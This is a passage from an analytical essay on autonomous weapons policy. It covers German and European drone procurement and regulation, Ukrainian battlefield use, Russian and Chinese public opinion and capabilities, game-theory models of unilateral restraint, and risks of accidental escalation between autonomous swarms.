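It was also reasonable to ask whether the drones worked. hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026) reports that the German armed forces apparently completed their first live-warhead tests successfully in September 2026, and that they expect at least a quarter of the drones to hit their targets in combat. By then the budget committee had also approved a contract with Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, according to Particle.news' *Germany Approves Rheinmetall Loitering Munitions for Bundeswehr Brigade in Lithuania*.

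Connor and Shelton describe drones that hover until an operator orders the attack, which would put a human in the loop. Helsing's own description allows for less human control. When it launched the HX-2 in December 2024, the company said the drone could search for, re-identify and engage targets without a data connection, and that a human would stay "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. If the human is only on the loop, the HX-2 could be an autonomous weapon.

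In *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), a written reply to questions from the AfD, the German federal government sorted weapons into those with automated functions, those with autonomous functions under human control, and "fully autonomous" ones beyond human control. It rejects fully autonomous weapons and wants an international ban on them. It wants rules for weapons with autonomous functions under human control. A drone that picks its own target while an operator watches could plausibly count as under human control, so Germany could field it without changing its position.

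The AfD also asked who would be legally responsible if a software error caused such a weapon to attack civilians. The government replied that it could judge this only case by case. When asked what it had learned from the long dispute over armed drones, the government said that the armed forces needed AI-supported weapons.

### The European Union's money

The European Parliament has called for a ban several times. In September 2018 it voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for negotiations on a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. The resolution excluded weapons designed to defend troops and civilians against fast threats such as missiles, and stated that European forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons. Another resolution, in January 2021, passed by 364 to 274. It also covered AI in areas such as health and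 justice, so the narrower margin doesn't show that support for a ban had fallen.

Neither resolution is binding, since defence belongs to the member states. But the Parliament helps write the rules for spending EU money, including the almost €8 billion that the European Defence Fund has for joint research and development between 2021 and 2027. Under Article 10 of the regulation that created it, the fund cannot support the development of "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over "selection and engagement decisions when carrying out strikes against humans". The article exempts "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

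This is binding law, funding depends on it, and few other places have anything like it. But it is easy to satisfy, because a weapon qualifies for funding if human control is *possible*, even if an army later switches that control off. The words "against humans" exclude weapons that target radars or empty vehicles, and the regulation does not define meaningful human control. In *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs found the wider debate no clearer.

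The rule also applies only to the fund's own money, so a government can still use its national budget to pay for a weapon the fund won't support, as Germany did for the Helsing and Stark drones. The rule therefore probably affects how companies design and describe joint European projects more than it limits what any one country can own.

### Britain, Belgium and Austria

Britain had armed drones years before Germany. In its 2022 policy on military AI, the government said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, but it opposed a new treaty because it considered existing law sufficient. It promised "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". In December 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons so that it could make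 policy about them, but the government declined. Britain's 2025 defence review set aside more than £4 billion for drones and other autonomous systems.

In July 2018, Belgium's parliament passed a resolution asking the government to work for an international ban and to ensure that Belgian forces never used killer robots. On 24 February 2021, Austria's parliament called for a ban on autonomous weapons without human control. A speaker in the Österreichisches Parlament (2024) described that vote as the basis of Austria's diplomacy on the subject. Another speaker there conceded that states able to build and use such weapons were clearly at a military advantage (Österreichisches Parlament).

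What each country stands to lose explains the contrast better than public opinion does. In the 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues, British respondents rated an autonomous defence system lower than respondents in any other Western country did, yet their government has been among the least willing to accept new law. Britain has a large arms industry and plans to fight alongside the United States. Austria is neutral, and Belgium was not about to build an autonomous weapon, so their parliaments could vote for a ban without cancelling anything.

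### Ukraine

Ukraine has had the strongest reason of any European democracy to let drones act alone. Its pilots steer small attack drones by video link, and Russian jamming often cuts the link in the last part of the flight. Ukrainian engineers responded by adding software that can guide the drone through that part. The pilot finds and marks a target on the screen, and the software stores an image of it and steers the drone to it even if the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

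This guidance does not make the drone an autonomous weapon, but some Ukrainian developers have gone further. The company Saker said in 2023 that its Scout drone had attacked on its own, on a small scale. Earlier that year, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital technology, had called fully autonomous drones "a logical and inevitable next step". It is unclear how often Ukrainian forces use drones this way, and companies that sell drones have reasons to exaggerate.

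Germany helped supply AI-guided drones to Ukraine before it bought any for itself. The Bundesregierung's *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (2025) deals with one that Helsing had developed with a Ukrainian partner and that reportedly did not need radio or satellite navigation. Pflüger cites press reports that jamming near the front cut operators' connection to another Helsing drone, the HX-2, and that the HX-2s on trial lacked the AI components meant to let them fly without a pilot. One Ukrainian unit counted hits or near misses in about 40% of its missions. Helsing called the early results encouraging and said it was too soon to draw conclusions.

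Experiences like these changed the argument in other European countries. Until 2022 Germans had mostly discussed drones as something a rich country might use against insurgents. Then Ukraine, a democracy, used them to survive, and its trouble with jamming gave voters a technical reason for autonomy that they could understand. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, said after the February vote that the army was benefiting from Ukrainian experience, according to StratPost's *German MPs Approve €540M Drone Buy*. Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, written for a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, that the armed forces cannot deter an attack without AI and need a new mindset.

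Some support for German drones may be a response to Donald Trump more than to Russian jamming in Ukraine. CBS News' *Just 1 in 10 Europeans now view the U.S. as an ally* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 poll in 15 European countries, only 11% of respondents called the United States an ally, and most wanted their governments to buy more European weapons.

### Did Europe give up its objection or narrow it?

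The argument that Europe gave up its opposition to autonomous weapons rests mostly on Germany. The Greens and the SPD blocked the purchase of 140 missiles but were later in government when Germany bought them, and the SPD then backed an order for 6,500 AI-guided drones. The defence chapter of the SPD's 2025 coalition agreement with the Christian Democrats (SPD, 2025) promises AI and combat-capable uncrewed systems but does not mention autonomous weapons. In 2021 the SPD had insisted that only people on the spot could decide to use a weapon, but the government it now belongs to accepts autonomous functions as long as humans keep some form of control. Several European states have also left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which suggests that a threat from Russia can undo even a firmly established prohibition.

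On the other reading, Europeans dropped their objection to armed drones but still object to machines that kill without any human control. The SPD already made this distinction in 2020, while it was still refusing to arm the Heron with missiles. The German government still supports a ban on such machines, and the European fund still does not finance them. Public opinion is at least compatible with this reading, since Jungherr and colleagues found that people were uneasy mainly about fully autonomous lethal force.

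The second reading fits the record better, although Germany's official objection was already narrow long before the invasion. The 2018 coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons "removed from human control", and the government used almost the same wording in April 2026. The wider reluctance that had kept even piloted drones unarmed is what shrank. Germany has given up little so far by keeping its narrow objection, because weapons completely beyond human control are still largely a conceptual possibility, as *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) observes.

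The German brigade in Lithuania would have to expect Russian jamming, and sooner or later a drone would lose its signal before an operator had approved a target. If German rules then required the drone to break off, Germany would be giving up a military advantage because of its objection to autonomous weapons. The government did not say in its answers to parliament what the drone would do.

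## Are Russia and China free of public constraint?

The argument from disadvantage assumes that Russia and China can build autonomous weapons without worrying about what their own people think, and this is largely true. In 2018 most survey respondents in both countries opposed the weapons, as did most Western respondents, but neither public has much power to make its government act on that view. The two governments face other constraints: China's leaders fear losing control of their own army, the technology is unreliable, and both countries use foreign chips. Democracies have strong reasons to want autonomous weapons, including one that comes from their voters.

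### Chinese and Russian opinion

In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 60% of Chinese and 59% of Russian respondents opposed using autonomous weapons in war, compared with 52% of Americans. Among opponents, 67% in China and 70% in Russia agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill, close to the 66% across all countries polled.

But only 8% of Chinese respondents were unsure, compared with 24% of Americans. Another 32% of Chinese respondents were in favour, and of the 26 countries, only India, Israel and Brazil had a larger share in favour. Among people who took a side, 65% of Chinese respondents were opposed, compared with 68% of Americans, 77% of Russians and 84% of Germans. So China, unlike Russia, was already one of the more accepting countries in 2018.

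Two 2026 studies also found Chinese respondents relatively accepting of autonomous weapons. In the four-country experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, they supported these weapons more than Americans, Brazilians and Germans did. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, the Chinese average for the autonomous defence system was 4.98 out of 7, higher than every Western average, though the gap with Spain (4.87) is too small to be sure of. Neither study included Russians, so the Russian evidence dates from before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

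Jungherr and colleagues asked a different question from Ipsos, so these results do not show that Chinese opinion changed from opposition to approval. German answers differed between the two surveys in the same way.

The samples are also a problem. Ipsos warns that its Chinese and Russian respondents represent "a more affluent, connected population" rather than the whole country, and it interviewed only 500 Russians, none older than 64. Jungherr and colleagues also surveyed internet users, and their statistical checks gave only borderline support for comparing national averages.

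People may also hide what they think. Russia has punished "discrediting" the armed forces since March 2022, and a 2021 Chinese law forbids insulting soldiers. Researchers can partly get around fear of punishment with a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub used one in Russia in spring 2022. When asked directly, 68% of respondents said they supported the war in Ukraine, but the estimate from the list experiment was about 53%. None of the surveys of autonomous weapons described here used this method.

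Fear could have pushed the answers in different directions. The Russian government resisted a ban in 2018, so nervous Russians had no reason to pretend to oppose the weapons. Fear is therefore a poor explanation for the 59%. China had said in April 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, so opposition was a safe answer there. The 2026 questions were about what "the military" does with AI, and a cautious Chinese respondent might well have chosen a high number. Only 6.6% of the Chinese sample said they could not assess any of the uses. Jungherr and colleagues interpret such answers as a lack of settled views rather than reluctance to speak, but a frightened respondent could have given an approving answer instead.

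Taiwan is the best evidence that censorship alone does not explain the Chinese ratings, because it is a democracy and its respondents rated the same weapon at 5.06. People in both places were more optimistic about AI than people in any of the Western countries, which probably explains some of their support. Chinese respondents also cared about human control. They rated AI that suggests attacks during combat at 5.40, which was 0.42 higher than their rating for the weapon that acts alone. This gap was larger than in Spain or Italy.

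### Could that opinion restrain the government?

In the United States, public opinion might affect a weapons programme through elected leaders, military advisers or companies. Neither Vladimir Putin nor Xi Jinping has to win a competitive election. Russia closed the Moscow office of Human Rights Watch, the original coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in April 2022. Chinese police have supervised foreign non-governmental organisations since 2017. Russian and Chinese citizens who oppose autonomous weapons have almost no organisations to join and no party to vote for.

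Companies are no more likely to provide a check. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related products and services that the Chinese army issued in 2023 and 2024. The army was looking beyond state arms makers, which have struggled with this technology, to commercial firms. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Chinese engineers may share the doubts of the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, but organising a petition would be much riskier for them.

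Authoritarian governments sometimes give way to public pressure. China abandoned its strict Covid controls in December 2022, soon after street protests. When Putin called up about 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country, and the Kremlin has since relied mainly on well-paid volunteers. Both policies directly disrupted citizens' lives, whereas drone software does not. The Russian case also suggests that public pressure can encourage the use of autonomous weapons, since a government afraid to order another call-up has a reason to replace soldiers with machines.

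### The Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing control

The Chinese army answers to the Communist Party rather than the state, and the Party demands absolute control of it. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, argues that this demand is the main obstacle to autonomous weapons in China. The operator of an autonomous weapon has to hand control to the software at some point in an attack, and Metcalf found that Chinese military doctrine did not accept this.

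Metcalf's evidence is indirect, because China's army publishes no policy on the ethics of AI. Its researchers avoid recommending one, since policy belongs to the Party, and summarise Western worries instead. In 2021 the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, printed two opposing views. One writer expected uncrewed systems to do nearly all the fighting eventually. The other cited civilians killed by American drones and insisted that humans must keep the "right to fire". Metcalf concludes that the Party had probably not settled on a position, since its censors allowed both views.

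More recent work also finds a real debate. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) identifies "Party-led human control" as a central principle of Chinese writing on military AI. It also finds that Chinese writers base ethics on national sovereignty rather than universal rules, and that China is deliberately ambiguous in order to balance international cooperation with its own security. According to MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control*, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson has said that military AI should be human-led, but the spokesperson was responding to reports about American practice.

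Western campaigners and the Chinese Communist Party could both support a rule that a human approves each strike, but for different reasons. The campaigners want a person who understands the attack and can be held responsible for it, while the Party wants forces that follow its orders. Software that reliably followed those orders would satisfy the Party but not the campaigners. Metcalf expected the Chinese army to adopt autonomous weapons once it had solved the problem of control, regardless of China's public statements.

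Distrust of the army can also be a reason to use more AI. Probasco and colleagues report that the army sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Such a system would suit leaders who prefer to rely on a few trusted commanders rather than hundreds of junior officers. But it would depend on radio links that an enemy would try to jam. If the links failed, the Party would have to choose between losing the aircraft and letting them act alone.

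### Unreliable technology and foreign chips

Fear of failure restrains any army, including one that doesn't answer to voters. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviews articles by Chinese defence experts. Many doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for war and worried that it might attack friendly forces, kill civilians or escalate a conflict. They also criticised their own army's data, sensors and testing. The experts were writing for Chinese readers, so their doubts are probably not just propaganda for foreigners.

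In 2018 a Russian military research institute acknowledged that the Uran-9, a small remote-controlled tank, had repeatedly lost contact with its operators in Syria. An authoritarian system may be slower to learn from such failures, because subordinates have reasons to hide bad results and journalists cannot easily expose them. Failures would then restrain deployment less than they seem to, since leaders who never hear about a weapon's faults have no reason to hold it back.

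Dependence on foreign chips limits some kinds of military AI more than others. Bresnick writes in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that China still relies on foreign semiconductors for its most advanced AI and that American export controls have slowed it somewhat. Probasco and colleagues found that the Chinese army was asking for chips designed in the United States, and they warn that looser controls would help it.

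A drone needs much less computing power than the large models that help a headquarters plan a campaign. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, tracks targets with a small Nvidia computer. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U, the Russian drone that reportedly finds its own targets, also used an Nvidia processor, in a Chinese-made minicomputer. Manufacturers sell such parts in large numbers for civilian robots and cameras, and Russia evidently obtains them despite sanctions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider it futile to restrict hardware to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. Export controls can plausibly slow the large models, but they have not kept AI out of Russian drones.

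### What Russia and China have built

Russia and China have both had autonomous weapons for decades, if the term includes ships' missile-defence guns. China also bought the radar-hunting Harpy from Israel in the 1990s. The strategic worry is about newer weapons that can find vehicles or people, and the evidence that either country has them is much weaker.

The best evidence about Russia comes from the war in Ukraine. Russian forces have used the Lancet there in large numbers, but its ability to track a target doesn't mean that it chooses the target. The V2U may well be an autonomous weapon. The description of it comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which can examine wreckage but has an interest in stressing the threat. Investigators can learn from wreckage what a drone's computer was able to do, but not whether a person chose the target on a particular flight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain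 that governments and manufacturers everywhere are vague about whether loitering munitions have attacked without human oversight. It is reasonable to infer that Russia has used some autonomous weapons of the newer kind, but nobody outside the Russian armed forces can say how often.

China has not fought a war with autonomous weapons, so outsiders must rely on displays, documents and research papers. In July 2024, Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Washington think tank CNAS, said of China's lethal weapons that none appeared "to have meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI" (CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024)). In September 2025, the army paraded uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the combat aircraft as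 autonomous, but the parade did not prove that the software in any of these vehicles can choose a target.

The procurement requests show what the army wanted in 2023 and 2024, not what it received. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems among them, and classified requests are not public. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* reports that researchers linked to the army have also studied lethal autonomous drone swarms for fighting in cities, possibly in Taiwan. This research is evidence of ambition and some technical progress, but it does not show that Chinese units have such swarms.

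Russia and China officially plan to go beyond the autonomous weapons they are known to have. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that both countries aimed to begin automating their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030. Governments often miss such targets, as the United States did with Replicator. On the public evidence, Russia is probably ahead of China in using autonomous weapons in combat, while China has far more industry to produce them. Neither has shown that it has a large force of weapons that hunt for people or vehicles without an operator.

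### Why democracies want autonomous weapons too

Elected leaders have good reason to avoid military deaths. In a 2012 article, the German political scientists Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig argued that uncrewed weapons appeal particularly to democracies because they are expected to reduce casualties, cut costs and make attacks more precise.

The evidence is mixed on whether voters would reward politicians for protecting soldiers. Soldiers' safety seemed to matter to the Americans in Horowitz's experiment but not to the Europeans whom Alparone et al. surveyed. Politicians may still expect voters to punish them for casualties, and that expectation can shape which weapons they buy.

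Many democracies are also short of soldiers. The US Army missed its 2022 recruiting target by about 15,000 people, or a quarter, though recruitment has since recovered. Germany had a little over 180,000 soldiers in 2025 and wants about 260,000 by 2035. A drone that needs a pilot's constant attention does little to ease the shortage, whereas one person might supervise dozens of autonomous drones. China has far more people to draw on, and Russia can pay or compel men to serve, although both countries have ageing populations.

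Jamming gives every army a reason to want autonomy, but autonomy is not the only solution. Russian and Ukrainian forces both fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands without a radio signal. The pilot stays in control, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. A democracy that objected to autonomous weapons could use these drones over short distances. It would have more trouble replacing autonomy at sea or in long-range attacks, where a cable is impractical.

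Democracies are not eager to accept limits on autonomous weapons. Brookings (2020) judged that the major militaries, including the American one, were unwilling to accept serious constraints on developing the technology because it might give them an advantage later.

### Do elected or authoritarian governments gain more?

Democracies may have an advantage in using AI on the battlefield. AI can quickly sort information and propose actions, but an army benefits only if someone is allowed to act on the results. Bresnick suggests that centralised decision-making may prevent the Chinese army from making full use of such software, and doubts that it has enough technically skilled people. A Western army that trusts junior officers should adapt faster, and it can buy from the leading AI companies if they are willing to sell.

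This argument is more convincing for software that advises commanders than for autonomous weapons. A drone that carries out fixed instructions from headquarters doesn't need a confident lieutenant, so it could help an authoritarian army avoid one of its usual weaknesses. The procurement requests suggest that Chinese planners hope for a benefit of this kind.

Authoritarian rulers may gain most from autonomous weapons at home. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or turn against the leader who gave the order, so rulers have to keep enough of them loyal. Machines would make that loyalty less important. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that autonomous weapons could threaten representative government for the same reason, unless democracies build in safeguards against misuse by a leader. They add that wars with fewer soldiers present would be harder for journalists and civilian leaders to monitor.

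Elected leaders would gain more freedom to fight abroad because they have more to lose from casualties. Simmons-Edler and colleagues see this as a danger, since the prospect of dead soldiers helps stop democracies from fighting endless wars. Aversion to casualties also complicates the claim that public opinion holds democracies back from buying autonomous weapons. Voters who dislike machines that kill also dislike losing soldiers, and a government can cite their concern for soldiers when it buys the weapons. Nobody has measured which feeling has more influence on procurement.

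## Does restraint by one side leave it worse off?

A democracy that holds back from autonomous weapons is worst off when its adversary would gain a great deal from being the only side to have them, and when its own voters would object to building them even in response. Voters who object only to building them first do much less harm, and can even leave their country safer than if nobody objected, because they make it easier for the adversary to hold back too. A small example from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, makes this reasoning exact. The example leaves out other defences, accidents, faulty intelligence and diplomacy, all of which affect the answer.

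### Two governments and four outcomes

Suppose a democracy and its adversary must each decide whether to field autonomous weapons or refrain, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives each side's score for the four possible outcomes, with the democracy's first. The numbers are only illustrations, and their relative size matters most.

| | Adversary refrains | Adversary fields |
|---|---|---|
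| Democracy refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Democracy fields | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the adversary does, the democracy scores one point more by fielding autonomous weapons. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the adversary refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the adversary fields them. The adversary faces the same choice, so both field the weapons and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A government that refrains on principle in this situation scores 0, and its adversary scores 4.

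Public opposition changes the democracy's scores. Suppose its government loses 2 points of political support if it fields the weapons first, but only 0.5 if it fields them in reply. The second loss is smaller because, in American surveys at least, opposition falls when people hear that rivals are building the weapons. Fielding alone now scores 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 for mutual restraint. Fielding in reply scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, still more than the 0 for refraining while the adversary fields. So the government prefers to refrain if the adversary refrains and to field if the adversary fields.

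It has to choose before it knows which will happen. If *q* is the probability that the adversary fields, the government can expect these scores:

- If it refrains: 3(1 − *q*) + 0*q*, or 3 − 3*q*.
- If it fields: 2(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*, or 2 − 1.5*q*.

If *q* is the probability that the adversary fields autonomous weapons, refraining is better when 3 − 3*q* is greater than 2 − 1.5*q*, which is true when *q* is below two thirds. The government should therefore refrain even if it thinks the adversary is somewhat more likely than not to field them.

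But the adversary's scores have not changed, so it still does better by fielding the weapons. A government that knew this would set *q* to 1 and field them too. The country would be as well armed as if nobody had objected, and the lost half point would reflect lost votes.

If the political penalty for replying rises from 0.5 to 1.5, a reply is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the government does nothing and gets 0, while the adversary gets 4. People who call public opposition a handicap fear this outcome. The government has chosen sensibly by its own score, but the country has given up the point of security that a reply would have brought. Whether the country is worse off overall depends on what the penalty represents. If it is only the votes that politicians would lose, the country is worse off. If it reflects a wrong that citizens believe they would be committing, they might reasonably accept some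 danger to avoid it.

The adversary's scores matter just as much. Suppose the cost of replying is again 0.5, but the adversary scores 2 instead of 4 for fielding alone, perhaps because the weapons work badly. It now prefers mutual restraint, which is worth 3. Neither side can improve its score by abandoning mutual restraint, so restraint is stable. But if each side expects the other to field, both will field, and that is stable too. This is an assurance game, and the result depends on trust. By the same arithmetic as before, the adversary should refrain as long as it puts the chance of the democracy fielding below one half.

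Public opposition helps the democracy against this adversary. Without it, the government would be tempted to field the weapons alone for 4 points, the adversary would respond by fielding its own, and both would end with 1. The threat of a public backlash deters the government from going first, so the democracy keeps its 3 points. Even voters who would forbid a response do no harm here, because an adversary certain of the democracy's restraint still gets 3 points for holding back and only 2 for fielding alone. In the earlier case, where the adversary stood to gain 4, the same voters would have left their country much worse off.

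Much of the public debate is about these numbers. People who see opposition as a handicap believe the adversary's score of 4 is realistic and the political penalty for replying is closer to 1.5 than to 0.5. Those who doubt that opposition constrains anyone put both political penalties near zero, which brings back the original table and leaves no restraint for an adversary to exploit. Campaigners for a treaty want to lower the 4 by making the weapons disreputable and illegal. Many also think 1 is too high a score for a world in which everybody has the weapons.

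### The argument that restraint invites defeat

Karp and Zamiska (2025) write in *The Technological Republic* that a durable peace often requires "a credible threat of war". Both work for Palantir, which took over much of Project Maven, and Karp runs the company. They attribute nearly eighty years without a war between great powers largely to American military supremacy. They argue that drone swarms will soon be able to find and kill an enemy at a fraction of the cost of conventional weapons, and that software will be the deterrent of this century as the atomic bomb was of the last.

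Karp and Zamiska's argument depends mainly on their claim that America's adversaries will develop battlefield software "whether or not we do". If they are right, only the right-hand column of the table matters, and a country that refrains is choosing 0 over 1. They want a new Manhattan Project and complain that the Pentagon requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, about 0.2% of its budget. They blame engineers more than voters, saying that the people best able to build the weapons are the most reluctant to work with the armed forces.

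Karp and Zamiska would profit if governments took their advice, but they could still be right. A more direct reply to their argument is that an adversary's decision to build autonomous weapons may depend on what the democracy does. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, described his own country's choices that way in 2016. He said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, but that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. If Chinese planners think as Work did, American autonomous weapons make Chinese ones more likely. The reply applies less well to Russia, because jamming and a shortage of willing soldiers in its war in Ukraine give it reasons to field autonomous weapons that are unrelated to American policy.

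A 2025 reply to Karp in Informed Comment disputes how much the West would gain from being the only side with AI weapons. It argues that earlier "miracle" weapons disappointed because the technology failed, enemies found cheap countermeasures, or morale and local knowledge decided the war. It also calls exclusive Western control of AI weapons a dream, since China has the money and talent to compete. Karp and Zamiska could accept that last point and still say that the West is better off if both sides have the weapons than if only its adversary does. The record of disappointing weapons is more damaging to their case, although it covers only past technologies and cannot rule out that this one will work.

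Brecher, Niemi and Hill claimed that "self-imposed and self-important legal and ethical constraints" put American forces at risk of "a decisive military disadvantage". A response in War on the Rocks argued that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and that the laws of war do not harm American interests. The response is right about the policy, so the United States is a poor example of dangerous restraint. But the absence of an American ban does not show that a country with a ban would avoid such a disadvantage.

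### Other ways to answer an autonomous weapon

In the example, a democracy that refrains does nothing. A real one would buy defences and could also strike back with missiles, artillery or piloted aircraft. Better defences would raise its score of 0 and lower the adversary's 4. If the political damage from replying in kind took 0.5 off the democracy's score, defences that raised the 0 to 0.75 would make refraining the better choice, even after the adversary had fielded autonomous weapons. If the same defences cut the adversary's score from 4 to below 3, the adversary would no longer gain by fielding the weapons first.

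It is uncertain whether defences can achieve this. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, list jammers, lasers, microwaves, nets, fences and trained hunting birds. Jamming the link between a drone and its pilot does not work against a drone that needs no pilot, but a net stops both kinds. The larger difficulty is that militaries are developing swarms to overwhelm defences with numbers, attacking from many directions at once. A defender who fires an expensive missile at every cheap drone will run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones.

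A defence against a swarm may have to choose and fire at targets faster than a person could approve them. It would then be an autonomous weapon, but a defensive one, like the guns that ships use to shoot down missiles. If voters accept it as they accept those guns, a democracy could protect itself with little political difficulty. It would still lack autonomous weapons for attack, which might be a disadvantage in a war at sea or deep behind enemy lines.

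A country that refrains can also prepare to field the weapons later. In a ten-year contest where the adversary again gains 4 a year from fielding alone, it scores 3 a year, or 30 in total, if both sides refrain throughout. If it fields first and the democracy follows after *t* years, the adversary scores 4 a year until then and 1 a year afterwards, which comes to 4*t* + (10 − *t*), or 10 + 3*t*. This is more than 30 only if *t* is greater than about 6.7, so a democracy that could follow within six years would remove the adversary's reason to go first. Putnam (1988), a study of how domestic politics affects diplomacy, makes the same general point that players who expect to meet again are much less tempted to break an agreement.

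The calculation makes a case for research without deployment, the most popular choice in ITIF's poll. That case depends on the democracy noticing that the adversary has fielded autonomous weapons, and on the adversary believing that voters would then allow a response. It also assumes that the adversary does not start and win a war in the meantime. For a country that borders Russia, six years of inferiority could be far too long.

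### Speed, accidents and escalation

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, make the most developed case that racing is more dangerous than restraint. Machines react faster than people, so an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. This gives each side a reason to remove people from decisions. They accept that speed is an advantage in battle, but argue that when both sides pursue it, neither has time to correct a mistake.

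They describe a hypothetical crisis in which two hostile swarms operate close together. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to decide whether the other is attacking, and a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden turn or a malfunction could make one swarm shoot. The other would shoot back, and the two countries could be at war before anyone decided to start one. Engineers could not test how the swarms would interact in advance, because no army lets an enemy experiment with its software.

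Altmann and Sauer support the scenario with accidents in civilian markets. In 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped cause a plunge in American share prices, which continued until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. No authority can impose such a pause on two rival armies.

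Slow human decisions have prevented disasters before. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems repeatedly gave false alarms of nuclear attack, once because of sunlight reflected from clouds and once because somebody had loaded a training tape. Officers had time to doubt the alarms because even the fastest missiles took at least ten minutes to arrive. They would not have that time if autonomous swarms faced each other at close range.

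Besides accidents, Altmann and Sauer expect deliberate attacks to become more common. Swarms would be cheap and hard to stop and would put no soldiers at risk, which would give an advantage to whoever struck first. They could also threaten the radars, command posts and submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues add in a 2024 paper that rivals of similar strength would be more willing to start small clashes if only machines were at risk, and that such clashes can grow. They also warn that weaker countries facing an army of machines, with no soldiers to kill, might turn to terrorism and assassination instead.

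In the table, the risk of accidental war belongs mainly in the box where both sides field autonomous weapons, because Altmann and Sauer say these escalation mechanisms would not operate against an enemy without them. Suppose the risk lowers that box from 1 each to −1 each. A democracy whose adversary has already fielded the weapons should then refrain, even if fielding them would do it no political harm, because 0 is better than −1. But the adversary still gets 4. Each side therefore wants the other to back down, a situation game theorists call chicken, and whoever commits first wins. The danger of escalation is thus a much better argument for joint limits than for restraint by one side, and Altmann and Sauer call for a binding international ban. Sauer (2021) repeated in *Stepping back from the brink* that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits.

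Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the danger to their own troops gives armed forces a reason to keep people involved. An army could also program its swarms to retreat when in doubt, though it would then risk losing to an enemy that had not. Nobody has yet seen two autonomous swarms meet in a crisis, so the case that this would be dangerous rests on analogy and reasoning. The war in Ukraine provides little evidence about such a crisis, since Russia and Ukraine were already fighting when they began using such drones.

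The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has taken the opposite view of speed. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment here means that an AI system does what its users intend. The memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. In a speech that month, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how quickly the forces adopt AI, not by whether it is reliable.

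A country that races can lose because its weapons don't work. AI often fails in conditions its designers did not train or test it for. In their 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of software that learns to recognise vehicles in forests and then misidentifies them in a desert. A weapon that passed its tests in Europe might likewise fail in East Asia, and its army might find out only in battle. Hegseth's answer is to put AI into operators' hands early and collect their reports within days. That should expose many faults, though probably not the ones a clever enemy would look for.

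### The missile gap

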